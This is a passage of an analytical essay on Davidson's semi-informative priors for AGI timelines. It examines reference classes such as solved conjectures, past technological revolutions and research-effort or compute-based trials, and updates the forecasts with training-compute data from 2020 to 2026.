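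On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time.

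The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those posed. At the historical rate of 1/170 a year, solving that share would take about ten years. This comparison is rough because the 4,000 problems are not a sample of notable conjectures, and most may be easier or more obscure. But the results also covered 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranking placed highest in all of mathematics. If the model fully solved the same 63% of these, the release contained about 57 solutions to prominent problems. At the historical rate, about three of the 500 would be solved each year.

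The share solved depends heavily on which problems the model receives. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, while 9% of problems yielded any published result in October. Like human mathematicians, models solve the easier problems first, so a sudden run of solutions does not establish a new yearly rate for the remaining problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

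The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, 167 years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

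The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks on university computers, which also found no errors.

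According to Konstantin Kakaes, the proof by Alpöge and Claude took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, whereas OpenAI's October results mostly came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises his report, which appeared in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Kakaes also quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

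If so, the proof would have been out of reach for most of the 167 years, because the theory it relies on did not exist, and the chance of success would not have been the same each year. The proof also fits poorly with the picture of a conjecture as a problem solved by one deep insight. According to Alpöge, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so in length it resembles a very large engineering project more than a single idea.

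The wait for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was ordinary for a notable conjecture. With a half-life of 117 years, about 37% of such conjectures stay open for 167 years or more. Adding the hypothesis to the AI Impacts data as a solved case would therefore hardly change the fitted curve.

### What happens to the historical rate

The larger change is that AI now does some of the work. The rate of 1/170 describes centuries of human mathematics. It rose in 2026 because of progress towards transformative AI, which Davidson had used the rate to forecast.

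This does not alter the 2021 calculation, which used data collected before AI had any noticeable effect, but it makes the class difficult to update. If AI raised the yearly rate tenfold, to 1/17, using this as the first-trial probability would increase the 2036 figure from 6.4% to 17%. But the formula would then treat the 64 failures up to 2020 as if the new rate had applied all along, although researchers had no help from AI in those years.

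Using the higher rate would also include evidence about AI's abilities, which a semi-informative prior excludes. A jump in solutions during 2026 is technically part of the research record, but it is informative mainly because AI produced it.

A forecaster could try to estimate how quickly humans alone solve conjectures by counting each conjecture that AI solves as open until that date, then removing it from the sample. If AI solved the Riemann hypothesis 167 years after it was posed, the Kaplan-Meier calculation would count it as unsolved for those 167 years. This works only if the removed conjectures are no closer to a human solution than those that remain. AI often solves the more accessible conjectures first, and people might soon have solved many of those themselves. Removing them would leave a harder sample and make human mathematicians look slower than they were.

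Mathematicians also increasingly work with AI, so many future solutions will have no clear human or machine author. Sempere's five-year and ten-year comparisons, due in 2028 and 2033, will include such cases. Data that stops around 2025 is therefore the most usable for a forecast meant to rest on human research alone.

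## Rare transformative technologies and limits on optimism

Research fields and mathematicians have reached many ambitious goals, so their records support giving AGI a fair chance of arriving within decades. Davidson's two remaining reference classes each give an upper limit on AGI's first-trial probability rather than an estimate of it. One contains technologies that transformed work and society, which have been extremely rare. The other contains the ambitious technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020, few of which seemed likely to arrive within a decade.

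### Two revolutions in 10,000 years

Davidson suggests two good examples of transformative technological developments: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in about 10,000 years give a rate of 1/5000 a year. AGI is only one such technology, so its yearly chance should be no higher. A first-trial probability of 1/5000 would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.3%.

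This calculation gives a year in the Stone Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. The result also depends on where the count begins. Counting the same two events from the first *Homo sapiens*, roughly 300,000 years ago, would give 1/150,000 per year.

Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. An ancient year in which technology improved by 0.01% has 1/200 the chance of a modern year in which it improved by 2%. Long periods of slow change therefore add little, and the starting point matters much less.

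The next step is to express all the progress before 1957 as a number of years at the 1957 pace. Davidson's results imply between 80 and 260 such years, depending on how much progress the forecaster thinks there has been. Two events in 80 years give a rate of 1/40 per year, and two in 260 give 1/130. The full report uses 1/130 as its limit, which is almost forty times the unweighted rate.

Other ways of weighting the years give similar results. The three that Davidson used to test very early start dates count 5000 BC to 1956 as between 139 and 220 trials, so two events give rates between 1/70 and 1/110. (Farming began before 5000 BC, but the earlier millennia would add few trials.)

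Davidson's limits range from 1/130, the strictest, to 1/40, which would allow even his most optimistic estimate from the record of research fields, 1/50. In his summary, he prefers a limit of 1/100, which gives the 9% probability by 2036 that he reports there for this class. A limit of 1/130 gives 7.7%. For 2100, the summary reports 35% in the text and 33% in a table. The table's figure matches a limit of 1/100, while 1/130 gives 29%.

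The weighting is plausible because a society that invents more things has more chances to invent something transformative, but two cases are too few to confirm it. Both revolutions began before the rapid growth of the past two centuries, the period with the most chances per year under this weighting. Much of that growth also resulted from the Industrial Revolution, so the calculation assumes that one revolution makes the next more likely.

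### How many revolutions to count

If there are n past cases, Davidson's range for the yearly rate runs from n/260 to n/80. The table converts this range into limits on the chance of AGI by 2036, using one virtual success and a 1956 start.

| Past cases | Range for the yearly rate | Limit on AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/260 to 1/80 | 4.7% to 10% |
| Two | 1/130 to 1/40 | 7.7% to 13% |
| Three | 1/87 to 1/27 | 9.7% to 15% |
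| Four | 1/65 to 1/20 | 11% to 16% |

More technologies count as transformative if the threshold is lower. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) compares AI with steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. These are general purpose technologies, which have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy. Adding farming would bring the total to four, though much of the effect of computers came after 1957.

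*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes a stricter view of such comparisons. It distinguishes several levels of transformation and places AI's effects on business and surveillance far below the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AGI would presumably have a larger effect than electricity did. The four-case limit would still be valid, since AGI cannot be more likely than the whole class of technologies at least as important as electricity, but it would be looser than necessary. The most useful limit comes from the highest threshold of importance that AGI would meet, which is also the one with the fewest cases.

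Historians could also reduce the count to one. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Phase transitions and AGI*, one participant argued that the Industrial Revolution had no single cause and may be the latest part of an acceleration that began around 10,000 BC. Another replied that only Britain and the Netherlands had substantial growth per person before the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and that their pattern of growth is consistent with a smoother transition between phases. A very crude analysis by AI Impacts places the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the long-run trend in world output. If that is right, a forecaster would do better to extend the trend than to count revolutions.

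Even if we agree that there have been two transformative technologies, the rate at which they appear remains uncertain. If total progress before 1957 was worth 260 years, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 1/730 to 1/40, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 2% and 13%. Davidson's 1/130 is therefore a rough estimate of how often transformative technologies appear, and the chance of AGI could be higher.

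The probability for AGI could also be much lower, because AGI is only one of the candidate technologies the rate covers. Someone who thought in 1957 that AGI accounted for half of the chance of a transformative technology would give it a first-trial probability of 1/260, which leads to a 4.7% probability by 2036.

### If AGI has no precedent

Some writers expect advanced AI to matter more than either the agricultural or the Industrial Revolution. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a future with AI that can do nearly anything people can, equally capable robots, and major advances in materials and manufacturing. It ranks that level of AI above both revolutions and treats only the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species as equally important. That rise was not a technological development, so on this view no past technology has been as transformative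 as advanced AI would be.

Davidson accepts that there may be no comparable cases, which he thinks makes the class less informative. His formula also fails if there are none, because it then gives a rate of zero and so no chance that AGI ever arrives. That cannot be right in general, since farming also had no precedent and still arose.

Laplace's rule gives a more sensible answer. With no successes in 260 trials, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/262, which corresponds to 4.7% by 2036. A considerably higher rate would also fit the record, since a technology with a yearly chance of 1/87 has a 5% probability of not appearing in 260 trials. That rate would give 9.6% by 2036.

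The lack of a precedent therefore lowers the limit somewhat but doesn't bring it close to zero. Without the weighting, the limit would be close to zero, because applying Laplace's rule to 10,000 unweighted years with no cases gives a 0.16% chance of AGI by 2036. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that progress creates opportunities than on whether we count zero cases or two.

*AidanGoth's Quick takes* (2023) counts the rise of *Homo sapiens* alongside the farming and industrial revolutions and examines the time between these events. The wait from early humans to farming was about 2,900 centuries, and from farming to industry about 88. If each wait is shorter than the last by the same factor, the next should be 88 × 88/2,900, or about 2.7 centuries, which would end around 2090. It concludes that history is consistent with another technological revolution this century. Two waits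 are too few to show whether the factor is constant, but the calculation does show that the rarity of past revolutions is compatible with another one soon.

### Whether a large impact implies difficulty

A common objection to AGI forecasts is that AGI would have such large effects that its arrival is unrealistic. Davidson included transformative technologies partly to quantify this objection. He believes a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is likely to be to develop.

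One reason to agree is that people search hardest for valuable inventions. They have probably already found most of those that were both valuable and easy, so any that remain are likely to be difficult. This reasoning is weaker for AGI than for a goal like curing cancer, because nobody had a digital computer before 1945. The lack of AGI in earlier centuries is therefore only weak evidence about how difficult it is to develop once computers exist.

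Value also attracts money and researchers, which should make success come sooner. An invention's impact depends heavily on what people do with it afterwards. Steam engines were on sale in 1712, but Kishtainy places the revolution they powered in the late eighteenth century. *AGI is not a milestone* similarly argues that general-purpose AI systems will need many complementary innovations before they raise productivity, and that they will spread on human and social timescales.

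The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions were changes in how societies lived, whereas Davidson's definition of AGI requires only that the programs exist and cost no more than human workers. If such changes come long after the inventions behind them, their rarity would be weaker evidence about when someone will build AGI.

People also disagree about whether AGI belongs in this class. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. These disagreements affect the forecast because someone who expects AGI to have modest effects has no reason to apply the limit, and so can consistently consider AGI more likely than someone who expects it to transform society.

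### Ten projects at once

Davidson also limits optimism by applying his method to several technologies at once. AGI gets a moderate first-trial probability because a serious research field is trying to build it. Other fields have ambitious goals too, and similar reasoning should give each a similar probability. If these probabilities together imply many more breakthroughs per decade than occurred in recent history, the individual probabilities must be too high.

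Davidson supposes that in 2020 research fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100, which he calls the conservative limit. If he expects fewer than 0.25, it should be below 1/300, the aggressive limit.

Ten projects over ten years make 100 project-years. Expecting at most 0.5 successes in that time limits each project's yearly chance of success to 1/200, and expecting at most 0.25 limits it to 1/400. Davidson's limits are 1/100 and 1/300. Both of his denominators are 100 smaller, so his limits match these if each project had already failed for about a century by 2020.

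An exact calculation also allows for failures during the decade itself. If each project began with a first-trial probability of 1/N and has failed for n years, the expected number of successes in the next decade is:

10 × 10/(N − 1 + n + 10)

The table shows the results for different lengths of failure.

| Failed years per project | Expected successes at 1/100 | Expected successes at 1/300 | Limit if expecting 0.5 | Limit if expecting 0.25 |
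|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1/191 | 1/391 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1/161 | 1/361 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 1/127 | 1/327 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1/91 | 1/291 |

With 100 failed years, the two expectations fall just below 0.5 and 0.25, as Davidson's limits require. A century is generous, since AI research had failed for only 64 years and work on quantum computers was about forty years old. Assuming 64 failed years for all ten projects would modestly lower the conservative limit, from 1/100 to 1/127, and the maximum chance of AGI by 2036, from 8.9% to 7.8%.

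Davidson's summary reports only the conservative limit, so it lists a maximum of 9% by 2036 for both current projects and past revolutions. The aggressive limit would have given 4.2%, the same as his central estimate from calendar years.

### Who chooses the ten

The number of projects matters more than their age. Given AI's record of failure and an expectation of 0.5 successes, a list of five projects gives an upper limit of 1/27, which would rule out almost nothing that Davidson considers plausible. A list of twenty gives 1/327, which would exclude his central value of 1/300.

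There is no natural way to settle the number. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) also selects ten key technologies, but these are broad fields, each of which could contain many separate goals. The commenter on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI timelines* who suggested applying the prior to mind reading also named "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age. A forecaster could include both or neither. In its diagrams of the method, Epoch AI describes Davidson's criterion as at least a 10% chance that the technology would be transformative, and notes that the criterion is arbitrary and that most items on the list are not central to their fields.

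A threshold of 10% also means that many of the technologies might succeed without being transformative. If only half of the successes were transformative, 0.5 transformative technologies per decade would allow one success per decade. Given AI's record of failure, the limit would rise from 1/127 to 1/27.

The expected number of breakthroughs also needs a basis, and history is the obvious one. Davidson's strictest rate for revolutions, 1/130 a year, implies only 0.08 revolutions per decade. If the ten projects were all on that scale and equally likely to succeed, and each had failed for a century, the limit would be about 1/1200, or 1.3% by 2036. An expectation of 0.5 per decade makes sense only if "transformative" here means something much less dramatic than the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

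The projects are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. This doesn't affect the expected number of successes, but it does affect the chance of getting at least one. If each of ten projects has a 5% chance of success in a decade, the expected number is 0.5 whether or not they are independent. The chance of at least one success is about 40% if they are independent, but only 5% if they all depend on the same advance and so succeed or fail together.

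AGI could be such an advance, since programs that can do scientific work might complete many of the other projects. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving and would bring nine other technologies with it, those ten technologies would account for the whole expected number of 0.5. A forecaster who believes AGI would have this effect should either give it a low chance or accept a higher expected number of breakthroughs than history suggests. The past is a poor guide to that number, because no earlier technology could have done the research needed for the others.

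Davidson considers the argument highly relevant in principle, because a method that gives unrealistic predictions elsewhere should not be trusted for AGI, but he puts "very little stock" in the exact numbers. He concludes that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might lead to implausible results for other research goals, but he has no good argument against lower values. The aggressive limit of 1/300 therefore has little support beyond an intuition about how many breakthroughs to expect.

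### The philosopher's stone

A related objection is that the method would give a sizeable probability to absurd events. For example, alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that would turn lead into gold. With the same inputs used for AGI (a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start), the method would give a 4.2% chance of someone finding it by 2036.

Davidson replies that the inputs should be different for the philosopher's stone. The first-trial probability should be lower because no serious research field is looking for it, and the start date should be earlier because people have searched for much longer. The forecaster should also give more weight to the possibility that the goal is impossible. Hardly anyone is working on it now, so there are few trials if the calculation counts research effort instead of years.

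These changes have a large combined effect. If the search began 2,000 years before the end of 2020 and the first-trial probability stays at 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 drops to 16/(299 + 2,000 + 16), or 0.7%. Suppose the forecaster also began with a 90% belief that the stone is impossible. If it were possible, 2,000 failures in a row would have had only a 13% chance of occurring, so the record raises that belief to almost 99%. The chance of success by 2036 is then about 1 in 10,000.

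For some unlikely events, Davidson recommends forecasting an earlier sign instead. People would see preparations for a large settlement on Mars long before it existed, so the method is more useful for estimating when those preparations will become visible.

His reply shows that the formula can give sensible answers for absurd goals only if the forecaster recognises them as absurd. Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle took alchemy seriously in the seventeenth century, so a forecaster at the time could have described the philosopher's stone as an ambitious goal that leading scholars considered feasible, and given it a first-trial probability like AGI's. It took later chemistry, and not just repeated failure, to make the goal look hopeless. AGI has better support than the stone had then, because humans already have general intelligence, whereas the alchemists had no example of lead turning into gold.

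## Counting research effort and computing power instead of years

AI research, unlike alchemy, has grown very quickly. If the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year, the rate Davidson favours, the field had more than 500 times as many people in 2020 as in 1960. Researchers in 2020 also had far more computing power. Yet a formula that counts calendar years gives 1960 and 2020 the same chance of success.

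Davidson repeated the forecast, counting trials in research effort and then in computing power instead of years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Much of the increase depends on the extra comparison each version needs to convert years into the new unit.

### Why a trial is a percentage increase

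The simplest approach would count each researcher-year (a year of work by one person) as a trial. At 11% growth, about 81% of all researcher-years up to the end of 2036 would fall after 2020. The formula's ceiling on the chance of AGI by 2036 would then rise from 20% to 81%.

Davidson rejects this definition because it puts most of the probability of AGI into a period of about twenty years, which implies more knowledge of how hard the problem is than we have. It would also leave the forecast for the next year as high as ever, even after an exponentially growing field had failed for 1,000 years.

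Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. This definition suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI will take thousands of researcher-years or billions. If the total grows by the same percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials.

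The definition can be derived from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of AI researchers. The model is:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative. Jones argued that φ must be less than 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved by a roughly constant percentage each year. With φ at 1 or above, that percentage would have risen.

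Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over all past years gives:

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR

R is the total number of researcher-years. Solving for A gives A = cR^m, where c is a constant and m is 1/(1−φ). A 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, m is 2, and a 1% increase in R improves the technology by 2.01%.

The last step is to assume that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption is not part of Jones's model. Davidson defends it by arguing that successive 1% improvements seem to involve similar amounts of real progress, and that the alternative, a constant chance for each absolute improvement, would make breakthroughs more and more frequent. That is a judgement about the history of technology that a forecaster could reasonably dispute.

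A percentage rule has a problem at the start, because the first researcher-year is an infinite percentage increase from zero. Davidson avoids this by assuming that the total was already growing at its steady rate in 1956, so some research must have come before then. If there were ten AI researchers that year and their number was growing by 11% a year, the assumption implies about 96 earlier researcher-years.

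### The growth of a typical field

The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson converts the calendar-year value and leaves for future work the option of looking up how many researcher-years other ambitious goals required. He reasons that if AI research had grown like a typical field, counting researcher-years should give the same forecast as counting calendar years. If AI research grew faster, each year of it contained more than a typical year's worth of trials.

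He uses 4.3% a year as the typical growth rate, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimate was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, total research grows by 1% in a little under three months. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year, based mainly on the record of ambitious research goals, becomes about 1/1,270 per 1% increase in total research.

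The whole calculation reduces to one ratio:

k = ln(1 + actual growth)/ln(1 + typical growth)

This is the number of typical research years in one year of AI research. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the 64 years to 2020 count as 64k failures and the next sixteen as 16k further trials, so:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16k/(N − 1 + 80k)

With actual growth of 11%, k is 2.48. AI's 64 years of failure count as 159 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. For N = 300 the chance is 39.7/(299 + 198.3), or 8.0%. The table gives the result for other growth rates, including a typical rate of 8.6%, the highest that Bloom and co-authors found for an individual field. (An appendix to Davidson's report contains the 8.6% results under a heading that wrongly says 4.3%.)

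| Actual growth of AI research | k, if typical growth is 4.3% | AGI by 2036, typical growth 4.3% | AGI by 2036, typical growth 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11% | 7.6% |

Faster growth raises the forecast less than proportionally because it also adds past failures. Steady growth cannot raise the forecast above the 20% ceiling for calendar years, since it multiplies past and future trials by the same factor. The forecast could exceed 20% only if growth sped up after 2020 or the count of failures began later. Starting the count in 2000 raises Davidson's central figure only from 8% to 10%, but it raises his high estimate from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the central figure to about 6%.

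Neither growth rate is well established. Davidson found no source that tracked the number of AI researchers over time, so he relied on indirect measures:

- The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over twenty years.
- Data from the OECD showed AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last decade of that period.
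- Attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018.
- A count of 22,400 published researchers in 2019 implies growth of 13% a year, if there were ten in 1956.

The typical rate is harder to defend, because choosing it amounts to choosing another reference class. The 4.3% figure covers all American research combined, so it mostly reflects large fields. Small fields may well grow faster, and AI was small for most of its history. Davidson accepts that this is a reason to use a higher value. Doubling the typical rate to 8.6% removes about three-quarters of the increase from 4.2% to 8.0%.

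Ideally, the typical rate would be the growth rate of the fields that produced the estimate of 1/300. Those fields range from steam power in the eighteenth century to gene editing in the twenty-first, and nobody has measured how fast most of them grew. Successful fields attract people, so they may have grown much faster than research as a whole. In that case, 1/300 already reflects rapid growth, and the adjustment counts it twice. Davidson writes that he tried to avoid this when he chose the calendar-year value, but we can't check whether he succeeded from the list of achievements.

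### An exchange rate between research and computing

In the computing version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Most of this computation goes into training, the process of adjusting a system's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. Epoch AI points out that this definition assumes growth in training computation is a key driver of progress.

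Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, including experiments and abandoned systems, but used the largest single training run because it is easier to measure and forecast. The largest run is an adequate substitute if it stays a constant share of the total, because both then grow by the same percentage. Epoch AI has since developed a way to check that share for individual companies by comparing the estimated cost of their final training runs with their reported spending on research computing.

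To set the first-trial probability, Davidson uses an exchange rate, X, under which one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest training run. A higher X means that computing matters less. He uses X = 5, based on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If total research grew by 11% a year, it roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research was worth about 5.5 doublings of computing.

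This estimate comes from one test over one short period. It leaves out other benefits of research, such as new designs for AI systems, and counting them would make X higher. It also uses a finding about how AI systems improve, which a semi-informative prior is supposed to exclude. Davidson concedes that the method is "not strictly allowed", but defends it as a rough guide to the relative importance of the two inputs. Using a single value of X also means assuming that the exchange rate stays the same however much research or computing there already is.

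With N = 300, the formula gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of typical research. At 4.3% growth a year, total researcher-years would multiply by about 290,000 over that period, or 5.5 factors of ten. Five times as many factors of ten in computing is about 27, which is the median increase in computation, counting from 1956, that AGI would require under this prior.

By 2020 about 17.7 of those factors had passed. Davidson starts from a computation that cost $1 in 1956 and takes the price of computation to have fallen by eleven factors of ten since then. Spending on the largest run had risen to about $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which adds another 6.7. If the largest run grows by a further d factors of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI is:

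d/(27 + 17.7 + d)

For d, Davidson assumes that the price will fall by two more factors of ten, a projection he took from Cotra's draft. He assumes that the largest run will cost $100 million by 2036 in a cautious case and $100 billion in an aggressive one. (His report's table for the aggressive case mistakenly lists $100 million.) His final central calculation assumes $1 billion. The table here shows the formula's results for all three amounts.

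| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | Further factors of ten, d | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| $1 billion | 4.3 | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| $100 billion | 6.3 | 22% | 12% | 8% |

The exchange rate therefore matters almost as much as the choice of past cases. In the cautious case, raising X from 1 to 10 cuts the forecast from 13% to 4%, while lowering the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 with X = 5 cuts it from 11% to 3%. A low X can outweigh even a very low first-trial probability. At 1/3000, counting calendar years gives AGI a 0.5% chance by 2036, but counting computation with X = 1 and $100 billion of spending gives 8%.

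The historical figures matter much less. Davidson writes in the main text that the price of computation fell by 11 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, but gives 13.5 in a note. Using the larger figure lowers the $1 billion forecast only from 8.8% to 8.4%.

### Anchors from biology

Davidson also tries to set the first-trial probability by asking how much computation went into producing human intelligence, rather than by using past research. He calls these comparisons highly speculative and does not literally believe any of them. They rest on an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that matching the brain's performance would take about 10^15 operations (single arithmetic steps) per second.

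The lifetime anchor uses the computation a person's brain performs by the age of 30. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, which at 10^15 operations per second gives 10^24 operations. The forecaster assumes an even chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches that size, and counts failures from 1956. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so by 2020 the largest run had reached about a third of that size without producing AGI.

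The evolutionary anchor uses the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons, which Cotra put at 10^41 operations. Again the forecaster assumes an even chance of AGI by that point. The forecaster also assumes that AGI needs at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers must run it for two weeks to fix its faults. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second for a brain, the forecaster treats AGI as impossible below 10^21 operations and starts counting failures there.

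The evolutionary anchor requires far more computation than the lifetime anchor but gives a higher forecast. GPT-3 was about 2.5 factors of ten beyond the evolutionary anchor's starting point, so few trials had failed. In the cautious case, the chance by 2036 is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, compared with 9% under the lifetime anchor, where the failed trials span 17.7 factors of ten.

Davidson also chooses which assumptions to combine. Combining the late start with the lifetime anchor would put half the probability of AGI between 10^21 and 10^24 operations and give a 30% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this combination because the estimates behind it are too speculative to justify that much confidence in such a narrow range.

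He also considers a simpler model for people who think AGI is very likely by the time training runs use as much computation as evolution did. The updating formula represents this view poorly, because its long tail forces most of the probability close to the start. The simpler model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41, and reserves 20% for higher amounts. Each factor of ten starts with a 4% chance, which rises to about 4.5% once the runs up to 2020 have failed. Failure therefore makes success at the next step more likely, whereas under the usual rule it makes success less likely.

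| Method | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread up to evolution | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson gets his 15% by weighting the four methods equally and the two spending cases equally. Two of the four methods start counting at 10^21 operations, and they account for much of the difference between 15% and the roughly 10% he gets from the exchange rate alone. The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because all four use the same forecasts of price and spending.

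### What has happened to computing since 2020

Those forecasts can now be compared with several years of data. According to Epoch AI, training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million.

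The table compares Grok 4 with Davidson's central assumptions for 2036. The last column gives progress in factors of ten, the unit the formula uses.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | Central assumption for 2036 | Grok 4, 2025 | Share of the rise completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $4.6 million | $1 billion | $490 million | 87% |
| Operations per dollar | 6.5 × 10^16 | 6.5 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 60% |
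| Total operations | 3 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 74% |

About three-quarters of the increase that Davidson assumed would take sixteen years therefore took place in the first five. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach his figure for 2036 in early 2027.

Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 are uncertain because they are based largely on xAI's often vague public statements and on an assumption about how much larger the training run was than Grok 3's. Epoch puts the run at 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $2 an hour. A separate calculation from the cost of hardware and electricity gives the same total. But even if the true amount of computation were half the estimate, about two-thirds of the assumed rise would already have occurred.

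It is less clear how spending has changed since then. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the cost of training large models has been growing 2.4-fold a year, which would have taken the most expensive run past $1 billion by the middle of 2026. But in Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

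Spending may have slowed, or the data may be missing the largest runs, because Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose training computation it can estimate. Cost estimates span a wide range even for a well-studied model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. The true range is narrower, since all three inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, but a run may already have cost $1 billion.

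### What the formula gives with the new data

With N = 300 and X = 5, the computing formula assigned a 6.7% chance to AGI arriving between the scale of GPT-3 and Grok 4. The calendar-year formula assigned only 1.4% to the five years from 2021 to 2025. Most of the probability that the computing formula gave to AGI by 2036 therefore fell in the first few years, although readers could not have known this from the date alone.

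If Grok 4 and everything smaller count as failures, the formula can be restarted from 20.9 factors of ten instead of 17.7. The table shows results for three levels of spending, with the 2036 price forecast unchanged.

| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Factors of ten left after Grok 4 | AGI by 2036, after Grok 4 | The same, evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
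| $1 billion | 8.8% | 1.1 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| $10 billion | 11% | 2.1 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| $100 billion | 12% | 3.1 | 6.1% | 11% |

These figures only show how the rule responds to new inputs, since the method still ignores what systems like Grok 4 can do.

The top row is hard to believe because it requires spending to only slightly more than double between 2025 and 2036. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost $100 billion by about 2031, five years earlier than in Davidson's aggressive case. At that rate, the cost would pass $10 trillion by the end of 2036, so growth has to slow at some point, and the forecast depends on when. Computing prices may also keep falling faster than Davidson assumed, which would add trials at every level of spending.

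The lifetime anchor shows how little the failures change a forecast under this kind of rule. Grok 4 used about 500 times the computation a human brain performs in thirty years, well past the point where the anchor gave AGI an even chance. Yet a forecaster who used this anchor in 1956 would have given a 46% chance of no AGI by the time of Grok 4, only slightly less than the 51% chance of no AGI by the time of GPT-3. The difference is small because each tenfold increase in computation adds little to the more than seventeen that came before it.

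### Growth in the number of researchers

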